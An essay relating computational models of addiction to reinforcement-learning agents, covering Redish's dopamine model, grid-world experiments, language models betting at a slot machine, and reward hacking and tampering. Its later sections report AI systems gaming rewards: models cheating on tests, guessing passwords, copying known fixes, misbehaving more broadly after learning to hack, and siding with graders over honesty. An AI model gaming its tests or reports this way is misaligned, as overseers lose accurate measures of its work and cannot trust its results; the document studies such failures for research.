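In ordinary reinforcement learning, the prediction error shrinks to zero as the agent learns a reward's value. In 2004, Redish proposed in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* that cocaine prevents this by raising dopamine directly. If dopamine carries the prediction error, each dose produces the signal for a better-than-expected outcome, even when the user fully expected the dose and its effects.

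Leaving out discounting, the model replaces the usual error with

δ = max[r + V(s′) − V(s) + D, D]

where D is the extra dopamine from the drug. The expression takes the larger of two numbers, so the error can never fall below D.

Suppose a lever delivers a drug with a reward of 1, and nothing of value follows. The learning rate is 0.1 and the drug's D is 0.2. The first dose produces an error of 1 − 0 + 0.2, or 1.2, so the lever's value rises to 0.12. The second produces an error of 1 − 0.12 + 0.2, or 1.08, and the value rises to 0.228. Once the value reaches 1, the error stays at 0.2, and every further dose adds 0.02 to the value.

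| Times received | Food: value | Food: next error | Drug: value | Drug: next error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 1.08 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.42 |
| 17 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.66 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 20.66 | 0.20 |

The drug's value grows indefinitely because the error has a lower limit. Without that limit, the extra 0.2 would act like a slightly larger reward, and the value would settle at 1.2.

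The model explains why addicted people still respond to prices and alternatives, but less as drug use continues. An alternative worth 2 has a higher value than the drug for the first 67 doses, but not after that. A cost of 0.5 is half the drug's value after 17 doses, about a fifth after 100, and 2% after 1,000. Redish infers that paying people to stay off drugs should work best early in the change from casual use to addiction.

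Redish thought it highly unlikely that value really grows without limit, because the brain compensates for repeated drug use. The simulations gave similar results when dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose, but the values stayed finite.

This imaginary user comes close to passing the persistence test. Suppose that after 100 doses the drug stops being rewarding, so r falls to 0 while D stays at 0.2. The first number in the brackets is now 0 − 2.66 + 0.2, which is less than 0.2, so the error is still 0.2 and the value rises to 2.68. The same would happen if each dose were painful, with a reward of −1. The user would pursue the drug more even though its effects had become worse and the user kept experiencing them. However, this happens because the drug has disabled the part of learning that would lower its value, while the user can still learn from disappointment about everything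 else.

Removing the drug restores normal learning. Even a value of 20.66, built up over a thousand doses, falls below 1 after 29 visits to a lever that no longer delivers the drug. Redish acknowledged that simple decay of this kind is a poor model of what happens when a reward stops, because animals can quickly resume an extinguished behaviour.

### The blocking experiment

The model predicted that an effect called blocking would not occur with cocaine. In blocking, an animal learns little about a tone presented with a light that already predicts food perfectly, because there is no prediction error to learn from. If cocaine always produces an error, the animal should learn about the tone even when the light already predicts cocaine. With the numbers used above, the tone would gain 0.02 from every pairing.

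In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this with cocaine and found that rats showed normal blocking. In 2010, Katherine Marks and colleagues trained rats on two levers that gave equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. Redish's model predicts that the remaining lever will still gain value with every dose, but the rats' behaviour didn't fit this.

Redish's model may still describe some animals. In a 2014 experiment by Jaffe and colleagues, all the rats showed blocking with food, and most showed it with nicotine. The rats that responded most strongly to nicotine showed no blocking with it, as Redish had predicted for drugs. They did show blocking with food, which rules out a general failure of blocking. Nobody has established whether rats like these are also the ones that choose cocaine over saccharin.

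Other researchers changed the model to fit the results. *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction* (2009) adds a reward threshold that rises with long-term drug use. The revised model predicts blocking with cocaine and fits experiments in which animals seek drugs despite punishment.

### Drug cues and other cues

Lehmann, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized cue reactivity in rat dopamine neurons after opioids*, tested the model's central prediction, that dopamine neurons should come to respond more to drug cues than to other cues. They recorded the same neurons while rats heard one tone that signalled sugar water and another for remifentanil, a short-acting opioid. The neurons responded about equally to both tones, although the rats would work harder for the drug.

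Opioids had changed the neurons in a different way. The neurons responded more strongly to the sugar tone, and even to a meaningless tone, in rats that had received the drug than in rats that had never had it.

In a second experiment, one sound signalled water and another signalled water plus remifentanil. The rats with a history of opioids reacted more eagerly to the drug sound. Their neurons also responded slightly more to it, but the same small difference appeared in rats that had received salt water instead of the drug. One rat did not react more eagerly to the drug sound despite a long history of taking remifentanil, and its neurons resembled those of the drug-free rats.

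This looks more like a general increase in κ, the multiplier in Zhang and colleagues' model of wanting, than like runaway value for one reward. It is also a problem for incentive-sensitization theory, in which the extra wanting concentrates on the drug. If the neurons respond more to everything, something else must direct the rat toward the drug. Lehmann and colleagues suggest that this direction could come from brain regions that track which events lead to which outcomes, or from local control of dopamine release, which their recordings couldn't detect. They didn't alter the neurons' activity, so they can't say whether the stronger responses caused the eagerness.

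### Stored value and sensitized wanting

Redish's model and incentive-sensitization theory both explain how someone can want a drug more than its pleasure justifies. Redish considers the model's value closer to wanting than to liking, and after 100 doses that value is 2.66 for a reward of 1. But Redish's model stores the excess in a learned value, which only new experience can change. In Zhang and colleagues' model, κ can change a cue's pull immediately.

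The κ model fits the shock-rod rats better than Redish's model does, because their pursuit stopped without the laser and resumed with it. In Redish's model, a value that had fallen during the day without the laser would recover only in small steps.

Gambling is also hard to explain with Redish's original model. *Disordered gambling* objects that the model gives drugs a unique power to cause addiction, since a slot machine doesn't add dopamine from outside. In 2007, Redish and colleagues offered a separate explanation for gambling, in which a win raises the value of the current situation, but a loss can make the gambler treat it as a different kind of situation.

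Suppose a gambling machine returns three times the stake 30% of the time. A player loses 0.1 on average for every 1 staked, but a player who credits the machine only with its wins will learn a value of +2. This player could keep going through any number of losses while still learning, because the losses never lower the estimate. The pursuit would depend on that false estimate, unlike sensitized wanting, which can exceed even an accurate estimate.

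### Agents with a drug

*Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir, 2018) describes one of the first attempts to produce addiction in an artificial agent. The experiment used the game Snake, in which the player steers a snake that grows when it eats and dies when it hits a wall or itself. Ordinary seeds gave a reward of 20 and made the snake one unit longer. A "drug" gave a larger reward but made the snake grow much faster, which made the rest of the game harder. One version of the drug gave a reward of 30 and added four units, and another gave 120 and added eight.

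Agents affected by the drug scored worse than agents for which it did nothing. The affected agents ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant, and the researchers suggest that these agents were stuck with a mediocre strategy. Addiction was certain under the paper's formula only if the drug was worth more than 55 times as much as a seed, but the strongest drug was worth six times as much.

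The larger problem is that the simulated drug is only a large immediate reward. Behzadan and colleagues started from Redish's model but left out the prediction error that learning can't cancel. Their agents could learn exactly what the drug was worth, so their behaviour is better evidence of short-sighted or incomplete learning than of addiction.

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran a more thorough set of experiments, altering one part of an agent's training at a time to imitate features of seven psychological disorders. Prasad chose the measure for each disorder before running the experiments. For addiction, the agent moved around a grid with a goal in one corner and a "drug" tile in the opposite corner. The tile gave a small bonus that never decreased, however often the agent collected it.

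Without the bonus, the agents spent none of their time on the tile. Bonuses of 0.01 and 0.02 made almost no difference: the agents spent 2% and 0% of their time there. That share jumped to 50% at a bonus of 0.05 and reached 76% at 0.1. Beyond the threshold for this jump, the agents gave up the goal entirely.

An agent that adds up its rewards correctly should show a threshold. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1, once. A tile that gives 0.05 per step matches that in 20 steps and then keeps giving rewards. Prasad cites Redish's model as the basis for the bonus, but here too the agent can learn the bonus's true value. With Prasad's discount factor of 0.99, the value of even an endless supply of 0.05 per step stops growing at 0.05 ÷ 0.01, or 5.

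Prasad then continued training the most severely affected agents. They spent 68% of their time on the tile when the bonus stayed, but 0% when Prasad removed it. The agents fail the persistence test because they stopped going to the tile once the bonus was gone.

Some of Prasad's other agents did keep their behaviour after its cause had gone. Agents that a penalty had taught to avoid a dangerous-looking route still chose it only 20% of the time after Prasad removed the penalty. The safe route still worked, so they rarely tried the other one and had little chance to learn that it had changed. When Prasad temporarily penalized the safe route, their use of the avoided route rose to 93%, and it stayed high after the penalty ended. These agents had lacked evidence of the change, whereas an addicted person experiences the disappointing outcome repeatedly.

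### Why habituation matters

Prasad's attempts to produce compulsive checking show how much the behavior depends on whether a reward fades with repetition. The first attempt penalized uncertainty, which made the agents check less. The second gave them a constant bonus for returning to a checkpoint. The agents ignored a small bonus and returned endlessly for a large one, never finishing the task, and no bonus size produced behavior in between.

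In the third version, each return within an episode earned half the bonus of the one before, so a starting bonus of 0.4 could never add up to more than 0.8. Checking increased gradually with the bonus, from a rate of 0.00 at the lowest level to 0.16, 0.26 and 0.29, and the agents still completed the task at all but the highest level. The decay works like satiation, since further returns soon stop being worth the delay. When Prasad removed the bonus, checking stopped.

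Prasad compared the altered agents with four controls: a standard agent, one that received random numbers in place of some of its inputs, one with the extra inputs but no altered reward, and one rewarded for novelty by random network distillation. Prasad concludes that none of them reproduced a disorder, but reports these controls only for the tasks with threats, so they don't show whether an agent seeking novelty would also settle on the drug tile.

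The novelty-seeking agent also had a checking rate of 0.14 in one of those tasks, close to the 0.16 that a moderate checking bonus produced. It completed the task only 6% of the time because it kept moving into lava as it explored. Returning to the same place is therefore weak evidence of compulsion unless the experimenter knows what reward the agent gets for it.

The drug result itself also appears outside the grid. Prasad trained a different kind of agent in a three-dimensional environment, which it saw only as pixels from a first-person view. Bonuses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 raised its time at the drug location from 0.00 to 0.63, 0.78 and 0.74 respectively, without reducing its movement. This supports Prasad's view that the behaviour comes from the structure of the reward rather than the details of the grid.

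### Language models at the slot machine

Language models can show some of the patterns that clinicians look for in problem gamblers. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models $100 each to play a slot machine with the odds described above, a 30% chance of paying three times the stake. The models could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, no model went bankrupt in more than 3.1% of its games. When the models could bet anything from $5 to $100, their bankruptcy rates ranged from 5% to 72%.

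The models also chased losses. After one loss, models that could choose their bets raised the share of their money at stake by 58% on average. Part of this rise is automatic, since a $10 bet is a larger share of $90 than of $100, but with fixed bets the share rose by only about 10%.

Larger bets alone don't explain the bankruptcies. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had to keep the bet it picked at the start, it usually quit after the first loss and went bankrupt in 5% of games. When it could change its bet every round, up to the same $70 limit, it went bankrupt in 85%.

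In an investment game where every gamble lost money on average, asking the models to set their own goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%, while telling them to maximize their reward had no such effect. The models also raised their targets during play in nearly half of the games.

Lee and colleagues use "addiction-like" only for the behaviour and don't claim that the models feel cravings. The obvious alternative to a learned motivational state is imitation, since models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about gamblers who bet more after losing. To test this, they put an example of a reckless player in the prompt to see whether the models would copy it. The example raised bankruptcies in only one of six comparisons, and Lee and colleagues conclude that imitation explains little. But a model could ignore one example and still follow patterns from its training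 text, which this experiment didn't vary.

Explicitly telling the models to maximize expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting in every model that had shown a gap. People with a gambling problem rarely improve so easily, so this effect fits imitation or a misunderstanding of the task better than compulsion.

The games also gave the models little chance to learn from play that the odds were against them. A player who makes 16 equal bets on this machine loses 1.6 bets on average, but results vary so much that about a third of such players finish ahead. Continuing to play therefore doesn't clearly show a failure to learn from experience, though it is a mistake when the prompt states the odds.

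Some evidence suggests that an internal state drives the betting. In two open models, Lee and colleagues compared internal activity before bold and cautious bets, and used the difference as a pattern they could add or remove. Adding it made the models bet a larger share of their money, and removing it made them bet less. Adding a different pattern, the one that best predicted how aggressively a model would bet, had no effect on the bets.

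The pattern that changed the bets may be a form of wanting, but a model imitating a reckless gambler would need something similar. We also can't tell from the pattern whether the model registers a win as good.

Each game started with the same fixed weights, so a hundred games had no effect on the next one, and nothing like sensitization could build up. To test for sensitization, researchers would have to train a model on its own wins and losses and compare it with a copy trained on text about gambling but never on rewards from it. If both bet the same way, imitation would be the simpler explanation.

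### An experiment on pursuit without reward

None of these agents kept pursuing something that had stopped giving reward while they were still encountering it and learning from it. With a few changes, Prasad's grid would be a good place to look for an agent that does.

The experimenter would first train agents with two tiles that each give a bonus, giving some agents long, interrupted exposure to one of them. The experimenter would then remove that tile's bonus and leave learning enabled. Some episodes should start on that tile so that every agent discovers the change. Moving the other tile's bonus to a new place would test whether the agents could still learn.

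An ordinary agent's value estimate for the empty tile should fall, and it should visit the tile less often. A sensitized agent would keep going there after its estimate had reached zero. Each visit should also carry a small penalty, because without one an actor can keep preferring an action after the critic's value estimate for it has reached zero. The experimenter could then double the penalty repeatedly to see how large a penalty the agent would accept.

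The experimenter could test for relapse by training the agents for a while on a grid without the tile and then putting the tile back. A return to the tile wouldn't be enough to show relapse, because the agent might have forgotten that the tile was empty, as neural networks often forget old lessons when they learn new ones. In that case, its value estimate for the tile should also have risen again. If the agent returned while the estimate was still near zero, forgetting what the tile was worth could not explain the return.

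A designer could guarantee this result by multiplying the agent's pull toward the tile by a number that grows with each exposure. That would be a useful check on the experiment, but the result would be more surprising in an agent without the multiplier.

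## Reward hacking and tampering

When a program repeats one trick for thousands of steps and neglects its job, the trick usually still brings reward. The program can look addicted, but in those cases it is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for the designer's goal) in a way that fails to achieve that goal.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition from Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only when optimizing the proxy worsens the agent's expected performance on the true objective. Suppose a coding agent receives a reward of 1 whenever its program passes a set of tests. During training, its pass rate rises from 60% to 90%, while the share of its programs that actually work falls from 55% to 40%. Both definitions count this as hacking. If the share of working programs had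 instead risen to 70%, the agent would still be cheating on some tasks, but the stricter definition would not count this as hacking because its work improved overall.

Reward tampering, or wireheading, means changing the reward signal, or the inputs that determine it, instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. If the robot's reward comes from a metal detector that senses the charging dock, the robot hacks the reward when it parks beside a steel cabinet that also sets off the detector. It tampers with an input when it tapes a coin to the detector, and with the reward function when it rewrites its program so that the reward is always 1. Tom Everitt and colleagues introduced the distinction between tampering with inputs and tampering with the function. Wang, Tian and colleagues treat tampering as one kind of hacking, in which the agent alters the tests, logs or tools used to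 evaluate it.

In hacking and tampering, the reward does not match the designer's aim, but the signals inside the agent may match each other perfectly. The robot beside the cabinet, for example, expects a reward of 1 there and gets it. Wanting without liking, by contrast, is a mismatch between two of the agent's internal signals, and it could occur even if the designer had chosen the reward perfectly.

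### Four possible outcomes

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues published small grid games for studying such failures. Several give the agent a visible reward and keep a hidden score for what the designer wants. In the boat race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track, and the agent earns reward by stepping onto arrow tiles around it. But the agent can also collect reward by stepping on and off the same arrow.

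In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave four language models text versions of the games without telling them the goals. In the boat race, Qwen3-235B-Thinking followed the track and averaged 24.07 in visible reward and 48.42 on the hidden score, while GPT-5-mini averaged 9.43 and 12.66. In one episode, GPT-5-mini stepped on and off a single arrow from about step 36 until the episode ended at step 50, even though its reasoning described this back-and-forth movement.

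The loop is clearly not what the designer wanted, but it is a poor example of cheating for a high score, because GPT-5-mini earned less visible reward than the model that completed laps. Its wandering before the loop began may explain some of the shortfall. Hacking is clearer in another game, where all four models took a shortcut through an area that the designer wanted them to avoid. In that game, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in visible reward but only 13.39 on the hidden score.

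An agent can also do well on the hidden score but poorly on visible reward. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41.27 on the hidden score but −1.64 in visible reward. It mistook the tile that switches it off for an item to collect and walked onto it.

Sometimes cheating earns no reward and leaves the task undone. *Tmax* (2026) describes a small language model, trained to work at a computer's command line, that cheated on two test tasks and scored 0 on both. In one, the model wrote in its reasoning that its solution was cheating and that it would fix it, but it submitted the solution anyway because the instructions didn't forbid it. In the other, it couldn't do the work, so it manually wrote the result it thought the grader would check for.

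| | Designer gets the result | Designer doesn't get the result |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gets its reward** | Qwen3 completes laps | Models take the forbidden shortcut; a curious agent watches static |
| **Agent doesn't get its reward** | Qwen3 switches itself off by mistake | The *Tmax* model cheats and scores 0; the robot drives to an unpowered dock |

An agent that wanted something without liking it could appear in the bottom row, but so could any agent that makes a mistake. Telling them apart would require the persistence test.

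Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the games with reinforcement learning, which widened the gap between visible reward and hidden score. They attribute this to a failure to explore. The models could already collect the nearest reward when training began, so they settled on that before they found a safer way to play. Larger models, hints to explore and more precise credit for each action didn't solve the problem.

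Some of the failures without training may have happened simply because nobody had told the models what to do. When the researchers told another Qwen3 model to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which is still less than half of what Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without that instruction.

### Hacking by current language models

Developers now publish hacking rates for their models, but the rates depend heavily on what the developers count as hacking and which tasks they use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, reports on episodes sampled throughout training. An older Claude model checked these episodes for attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task's materials.

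On a large set of coding tasks, such cheating earned a reward in about 0.06% of the new model's episodes, compared with 0.12–0.44% for earlier Claude models. On a different set of tasks, the checker flagged attempts to cheat in roughly 20–28% of each model's episodes, and the new model had the lowest rate.

If an attempt has no downside and works once in a few hundred tries, an agent that maximizes reward has no reason to stop trying. Its persistence may look compulsive even though it is consistent with maximizing reward. Anthropic also notes that whether an attempt is bad often depends on the context.

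The same document traces one hack to a small fraction of training tasks in which the model had to operate a computer that showed a login screen, without being given a password. The training rewarded models that guessed. When the developers tested Claude models on new tasks with login screens, every model tried to guess the password every time. On another set of new tasks, the latest model hacked in about 15% of cases. An audit found that around half of the computer-use training environments rewarded hacking or made it possible, and the company removed those environments from future training until it could improve them. This is what the bad-proxy explanation predicts, since the models had learned to do what training rewarded.

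Hacking can also inflate the scores used to compare models. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes a study by Cursor, a coding-tool company, of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software bugs that programmers have already fixed. In 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes, the model had found the existing fix instead of working one out. Its score fell sharply when Cursor blocked access to the internet and the project's later history. A programmer at work would be right to look up a known fix, so this is hacking only because the benchmark was meant to measure whether the model could work out a fix itself.

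In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning on open models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the researchers told them to look for exploits. A flawed reward isn't enough to produce hacking if the agent rarely finds the flaw.

### From hacking to other misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models misbehaved in unrelated tests after learning to reward hack in the company's own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom tried to reproduce this with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute and described their work in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

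In one version of the experiment, researchers described several exploits to four models, told the models not to use them, and then trained them on programming problems where the exploits worked. All four learned to hack in most of the training set-ups. In another version, the models learned about the exploits from about 70,000 made-up documents, and two of the four went on to hack.

Learning to hack can lead to wider misbehaviour, but how much varies greatly between models and tests. One of the worst models misbehaved in 65% of trials of a test where it could frame a colleague, but in only 2.5% to 5.5% of trials in three other tests. Hacking also isn't the only cause, because two models became more misaligned just from training on the documents, before they had received any reward for hacking.

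A general tendency to do whatever seems likely to score well might spread. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking and separates it from hacking. A model can hack by following a narrow rule, such as skipping difficult tests, without considering how anyone will grade it. A reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour scores highly.

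To measure reward-seeking, researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred another, and the other set reversed these preferences. The difference in how the two copies then wrote code showed whose preference the model followed.

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to OpenAI's o3 model at several stages of training, all before any safety training. As reinforcement learning went on, the model sided with the grader more and more, while its responses to other authorities changed little. Late in training, its honesty also depended on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task.

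The copies changed their behaviour because their beliefs about the grader had changed, even though they had received no reward for the new behaviour. This looks more like a person carrying out a plan than like incentive salience, which can work against belief, as it does in cocaine users who pick at white granules they know aren't cocaine. The experiment didn't measure any additional pull toward particular exploits, so it doesn't rule one out.

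### A reward with a limit

Many hacks work because the agent can collect the proxy reward without limit. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether an agent would still exploit a reward whose total could never be large.

In the main task, an agent in a small grid must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earns a reward of slightly less than 1, depending on how long it takes. The agent also has three needs, for exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each need is a number h between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. Seeing a new view lowers the need to explore by 0.1. Picking up the key lowers the second need to 0, and opening the door lowers the third to 0.

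The drive is the sum of the squared needs:

D = h_explore² + h_grasp² + h_open²

As in Keramati and Gutkin's model, the reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls, and it is negative if the drive rises. Over an episode, the intermediate drive values cancel, so the rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final one. The starting drive is 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, and the final drive can't be less than 0, so no episode can yield more than 0.75 in relief. Discounting can't raise this limit, because any rise in the drive comes before the relief that offsets it and is therefore discounted less.

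Metoyer then added an action that set all three needs to 0 at once, so that the agent could tamper with the inputs to its reward. Using this action at the start earns the full 0.75. If each need then grows by 1/160 per step, after ten steps all three are at 0.0625 and the drive is about 0.012. The agent has lost that 0.012 in reward as the needs grew, so using the action again only earns it back.

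Reaching the goal is worth much more than pressing the reset repeatedly. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the task and found that an agent could always earn a total discounted reward of at least 1.462 by pressing the reset once or twice and also reaching the goal. An agent that never reached the goal could earn at most 0.75.

### What the agents did

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method. Needs grew at one of two rates, and training was run with and without a common step that rescales the learning signal in each batch of experience. The agents learned to solve the task in 71 of 80 runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, where the agent had to find a key, open a door and pick up a ball, they learned in all 20 runs without the reset and in none of the 20 with it.

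The needs helped agents that had no reset action. At the slower growth rate, with rescaling, these agents solved the first task in all 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents that received only the task reward. Agents with both needs and the reset action solved it in only one run.

Charging for the reset fixed the problem. Metoyer trained new agents at several costs per press:

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing | Typical episode length |
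|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% | 635 steps |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% | 627 steps |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% | 35 steps |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.0% | 22 steps |

A penalty of 0.1 is enough to discourage pressing the reset, which can earn 0.75, because an agent that solves the task relieves most of its needs on the way, so pressing mainly brings that relief sooner. In a simplified version of the task, the best strategy no longer includes the reset once the penalty per press exceeds 0.0114. That value lies between the two penalties where the agents' behaviour changed, although the simplified version leaves out the need to explore.

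### Satisfaction without pursuit

The agents with a free reset were almost fully satisfied. When Metoyer replayed their trained policies, the drive averaged between 0.018 and 0.043, compared with 0.75 at the start of an episode. They collected 93–96% of the available relief. But their total of about 0.7 was less than half of what they would have earned by also reaching the goal.

The trained agents didn't seem to be pursuing anything in particular, including the reset. An agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press the reset in about 14% of steps. When needs grew slowly, the trained agents pressed it in 6% or 10% of steps, depending on the rescaling. When needs grew quickly, they pressed it in 27% or 19%. They had adjusted how often they pressed the reset, but their choices were otherwise almost as varied as random ones. They picked up the key in most episodes and rarely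 opened the door.

If relief is the counterpart of liking, these agents had nearly all the liking available to them and very little wanting. They were the reverse of addicts and more like the rats without dopamine, which still liked sugar but didn't seek food.

The comparison with the rats is limited because the rats were drawn to food until the experimenters damaged that drive, whereas most of these agents never developed a drive toward the goal. The agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs, usually early in training. Of the 77 agents that reached it and later failed, only 7 had partly learned to reach it before they got worse.

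Metoyer suggests that the agents had little reason to learn. An agent acting at random already resets its needs about every seven steps, before they have grown much, so it gets most of the available relief without skill. The small, frequent rewards from pressing may also obscure the rare reward for reaching the goal. Metoyer didn't test this explanation or vary how strongly the training encouraged random actions. That setting could matter a lot for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

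### Picking up the same key

Some agents without a reset action relieved a need another way, by dropping the key and picking it up again, which Metoyer calls farming. Farming became more common as needs grew faster. None of the 20 agents did it when needs grew by 1/160 per step, 9 did at 1/40, and 18 did at 1/30.

This behaviour looks more compulsive than pressing the reset, because it left the agents worse off. In the fastest version, their needs contributed an average of between −1.54 and −1.27 per episode, because the agents kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. But each pick-up brought relief, and the loss came from the neglected needs, so the agents don't pass the persistence test.

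The farming disappeared in the first task when Metoyer turned off the rescaling of the learning signal. In the second task, agents picked up the key repeatedly early in training, but almost all stopped as they learned to finish the task.

Metoyer recorded 23 hypotheses before the experiments, and the results didn't support 9 of them. One was that farming would persist in the second task as well. Another was that agents would stop farming if they spent some early training close to the goal, but 10 of 20 agents trained this way still farmed, compared with 9 of 20 trained without it. Metoyer had also predicted that needs that kept growing would make agents learn faster, as if under time pressure, but they didn't.

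In the most relevant failed prediction, Metoyer greatly underestimated how much a penalty of 0.1 would discourage agents from pressing the reset. Metoyer expected 17 of 20 agents to keep using it and only 3 to solve the task. Instead, 7 still pressed it at least once per episode on average, and all 20 solved the task.

### When the exploit stops paying

The simplest explanation of reward hacking is that the agent learned what its reward reinforced, and the reward didn't match the designer's aim. An explanation based on incentive salience must also assume that the agent is drawn to the exploit more strongly than the exploit's learned value would predict. Both explanations predict that the agent will use the exploit while it is rewarded, but their predictions differ once conditions change.

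| Change | Bad proxy only | Bad proxy and incentive salience |
|---|---|---|
| The exploit stops paying and the agent keeps learning | The agent uses it less as its estimate falls | The agent keeps using it after its estimate has reached zero |
| The exploit costs more than it gains | The agent learns to stop | The agent continues, and accepts higher costs after longer exposure |
| A cue for the exploit returns after a long break | The agent acts on its current estimate | The cue triggers the exploit even if the estimate is near zero |

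The evidence so far gives no reason to add incentive salience, but none of it is a direct test. Metoyer's agents faced the same reset penalty from the start of training. The results show that agents don't learn to overuse a penalized reset, but not that agents used to resetting without a penalty would stop once one was added. Cursor removed the exploit, so its model couldn't have kept using it. The *Tmax* model's two hacks earned nothing, but they happened during a test, when the model was no longer learning from its scores.

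A direct test would continue training a model that already hacks, with the exploit still available but no longer rewarded. The training method could confound the result. GRPO, a common method for training language models, has the model write several responses to the same problem and compares their scores. If every response hacks and scores 0, the comparison provides no signal for changing the model's behavior. The model could then go on hacking indefinitely without anything like incentive salience.

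The test would therefore need problems that the model sometimes solves honestly. Honest solutions would score higher than hacks, so ordinary learning should make hacking less common. If the model correctly predicted that a hack would score 0 and an honest attempt would probably score more, but still chose the hack after long training, a bad proxy alone would not explain the choice.

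## Designing drives

A reward for novelty, relief or checking can speed up learning, but an agent may also pursue it instead of the task it was meant to help with. Research on wanting and liking suggests several ways to prevent this. Engineers had already found some of them without studying brains, so it is worth asking in each case whether the neuroscience added anything.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

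Designers add a curiosity bonus to change how an agent learns, but they usually want the best behaviour for the task to stay the same. Potential-based shaping, which requires a fixed score for each state, guarantees this because its extra rewards cancel out over a whole path. A curiosity bonus doesn't fit the original formula because it depends on everything the agent has seen so far.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, found a way to convert such bonuses so that the agent receives them as usual until the last step of an episode, when it loses them all. The deduction for each bonus is larger than the bonus, to make up for discounting.

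Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of its first three steps, and the episode ends on the fourth. At the start, the bonuses are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81, or 2.71. The deduction on the final step is 1/0.729 + 1/0.81 + 1/0.9, or about 3.72. Multiplying this by 0.729 to discount it to the start gives 2.71 again, so the bonuses add nothing to the agent's total for the episode. The proof requires that a bonus never depends on what the agent does later. Most curiosity rewards meet this condition, but empowerment doesn't.

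In a variation on the method, the agent loses each bonus a fixed number of steps after earning it. Forbes and colleagues tested both versions on the key-and-door task that Metoyer later used, with a bonus that shrank each time the agent returned to the same place. At the largest bonus size they tried, an agent with the ordinary bonus had a reason to linger, because pausing for one step on a newly entered square earned 0.0125 and reduced the reward for reaching the goal by at most 0.005.

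| Novelty bonus | Training steps needed | Average episode afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None | never learned | 635 steps |
| Ordinary | 6.07 million | 62 steps |
| Deducted at the end | never learned | 635 steps |
| Deducted at the end, average bonus subtracted first | 1.26 million | 51 steps |
| Deducted ten steps later | 1.18 million | 38 steps |
| Deducted one step later | 5.86 million | 36 steps |

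Conversion mostly worked well, but with one converted bonus the agent did as poorly as it did with no bonus. The guarantee still held in that case, because it covers only which policy is best, and an agent may never find that policy.

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) exposed this weakness more clearly in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* by trying the conversions on a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents that lost their bonuses at the end of the episode never scored a point. With a γ of 0.99, a bonus of 1 at the start of a thousand-step episode requires a final deduction of about 23,000, which outweighs everything else the agent could learn from. Agents that lost their bonuses after a shorter delay avoided such large deductions but still scored less than agents with an unconverted bonus. A third method reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Its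 scores fell as the bonus approached zero and never recovered.

This design did not draw on neuroscience. Dayan borrowed shaping from reinforcement learning to explain why animals have liking. Dayan's account does imply that a bonus should be subtracted when better evidence arrives, as the bonus for sweetness is at digestion, rather than at some distant end point. Forbes and colleagues also found that long delays cause problems, but they learned this from their agents rather than from neuroscience.

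### Letting the pull fade

A reward that shrinks with repetition gives an agent less reason to keep repeating the same behaviour. *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness* (2014) points out that two basic theories in psychology make opposite predictions about repetition. In reinforcement, repeating a reward strengthens the behaviour that produces it, whereas in habituation, repeating a stimulus weakens the response to it. A designer can combine the two effects so that an event trains the agent at first and then loses its effect.

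Two simple comparisons by Metoyer show why it matters whether a bonus shrinks or stops when an event is repeated. When agents received a constant bonus every time they picked something up or changed a door, all 20 exploited it, with about 297 pick-ups per episode. In separate runs, agents received the bonus only once per episode for each event, and all 20 learned the task. Prasad's checking bonus, which halved with each return, also let most agents finish their task.

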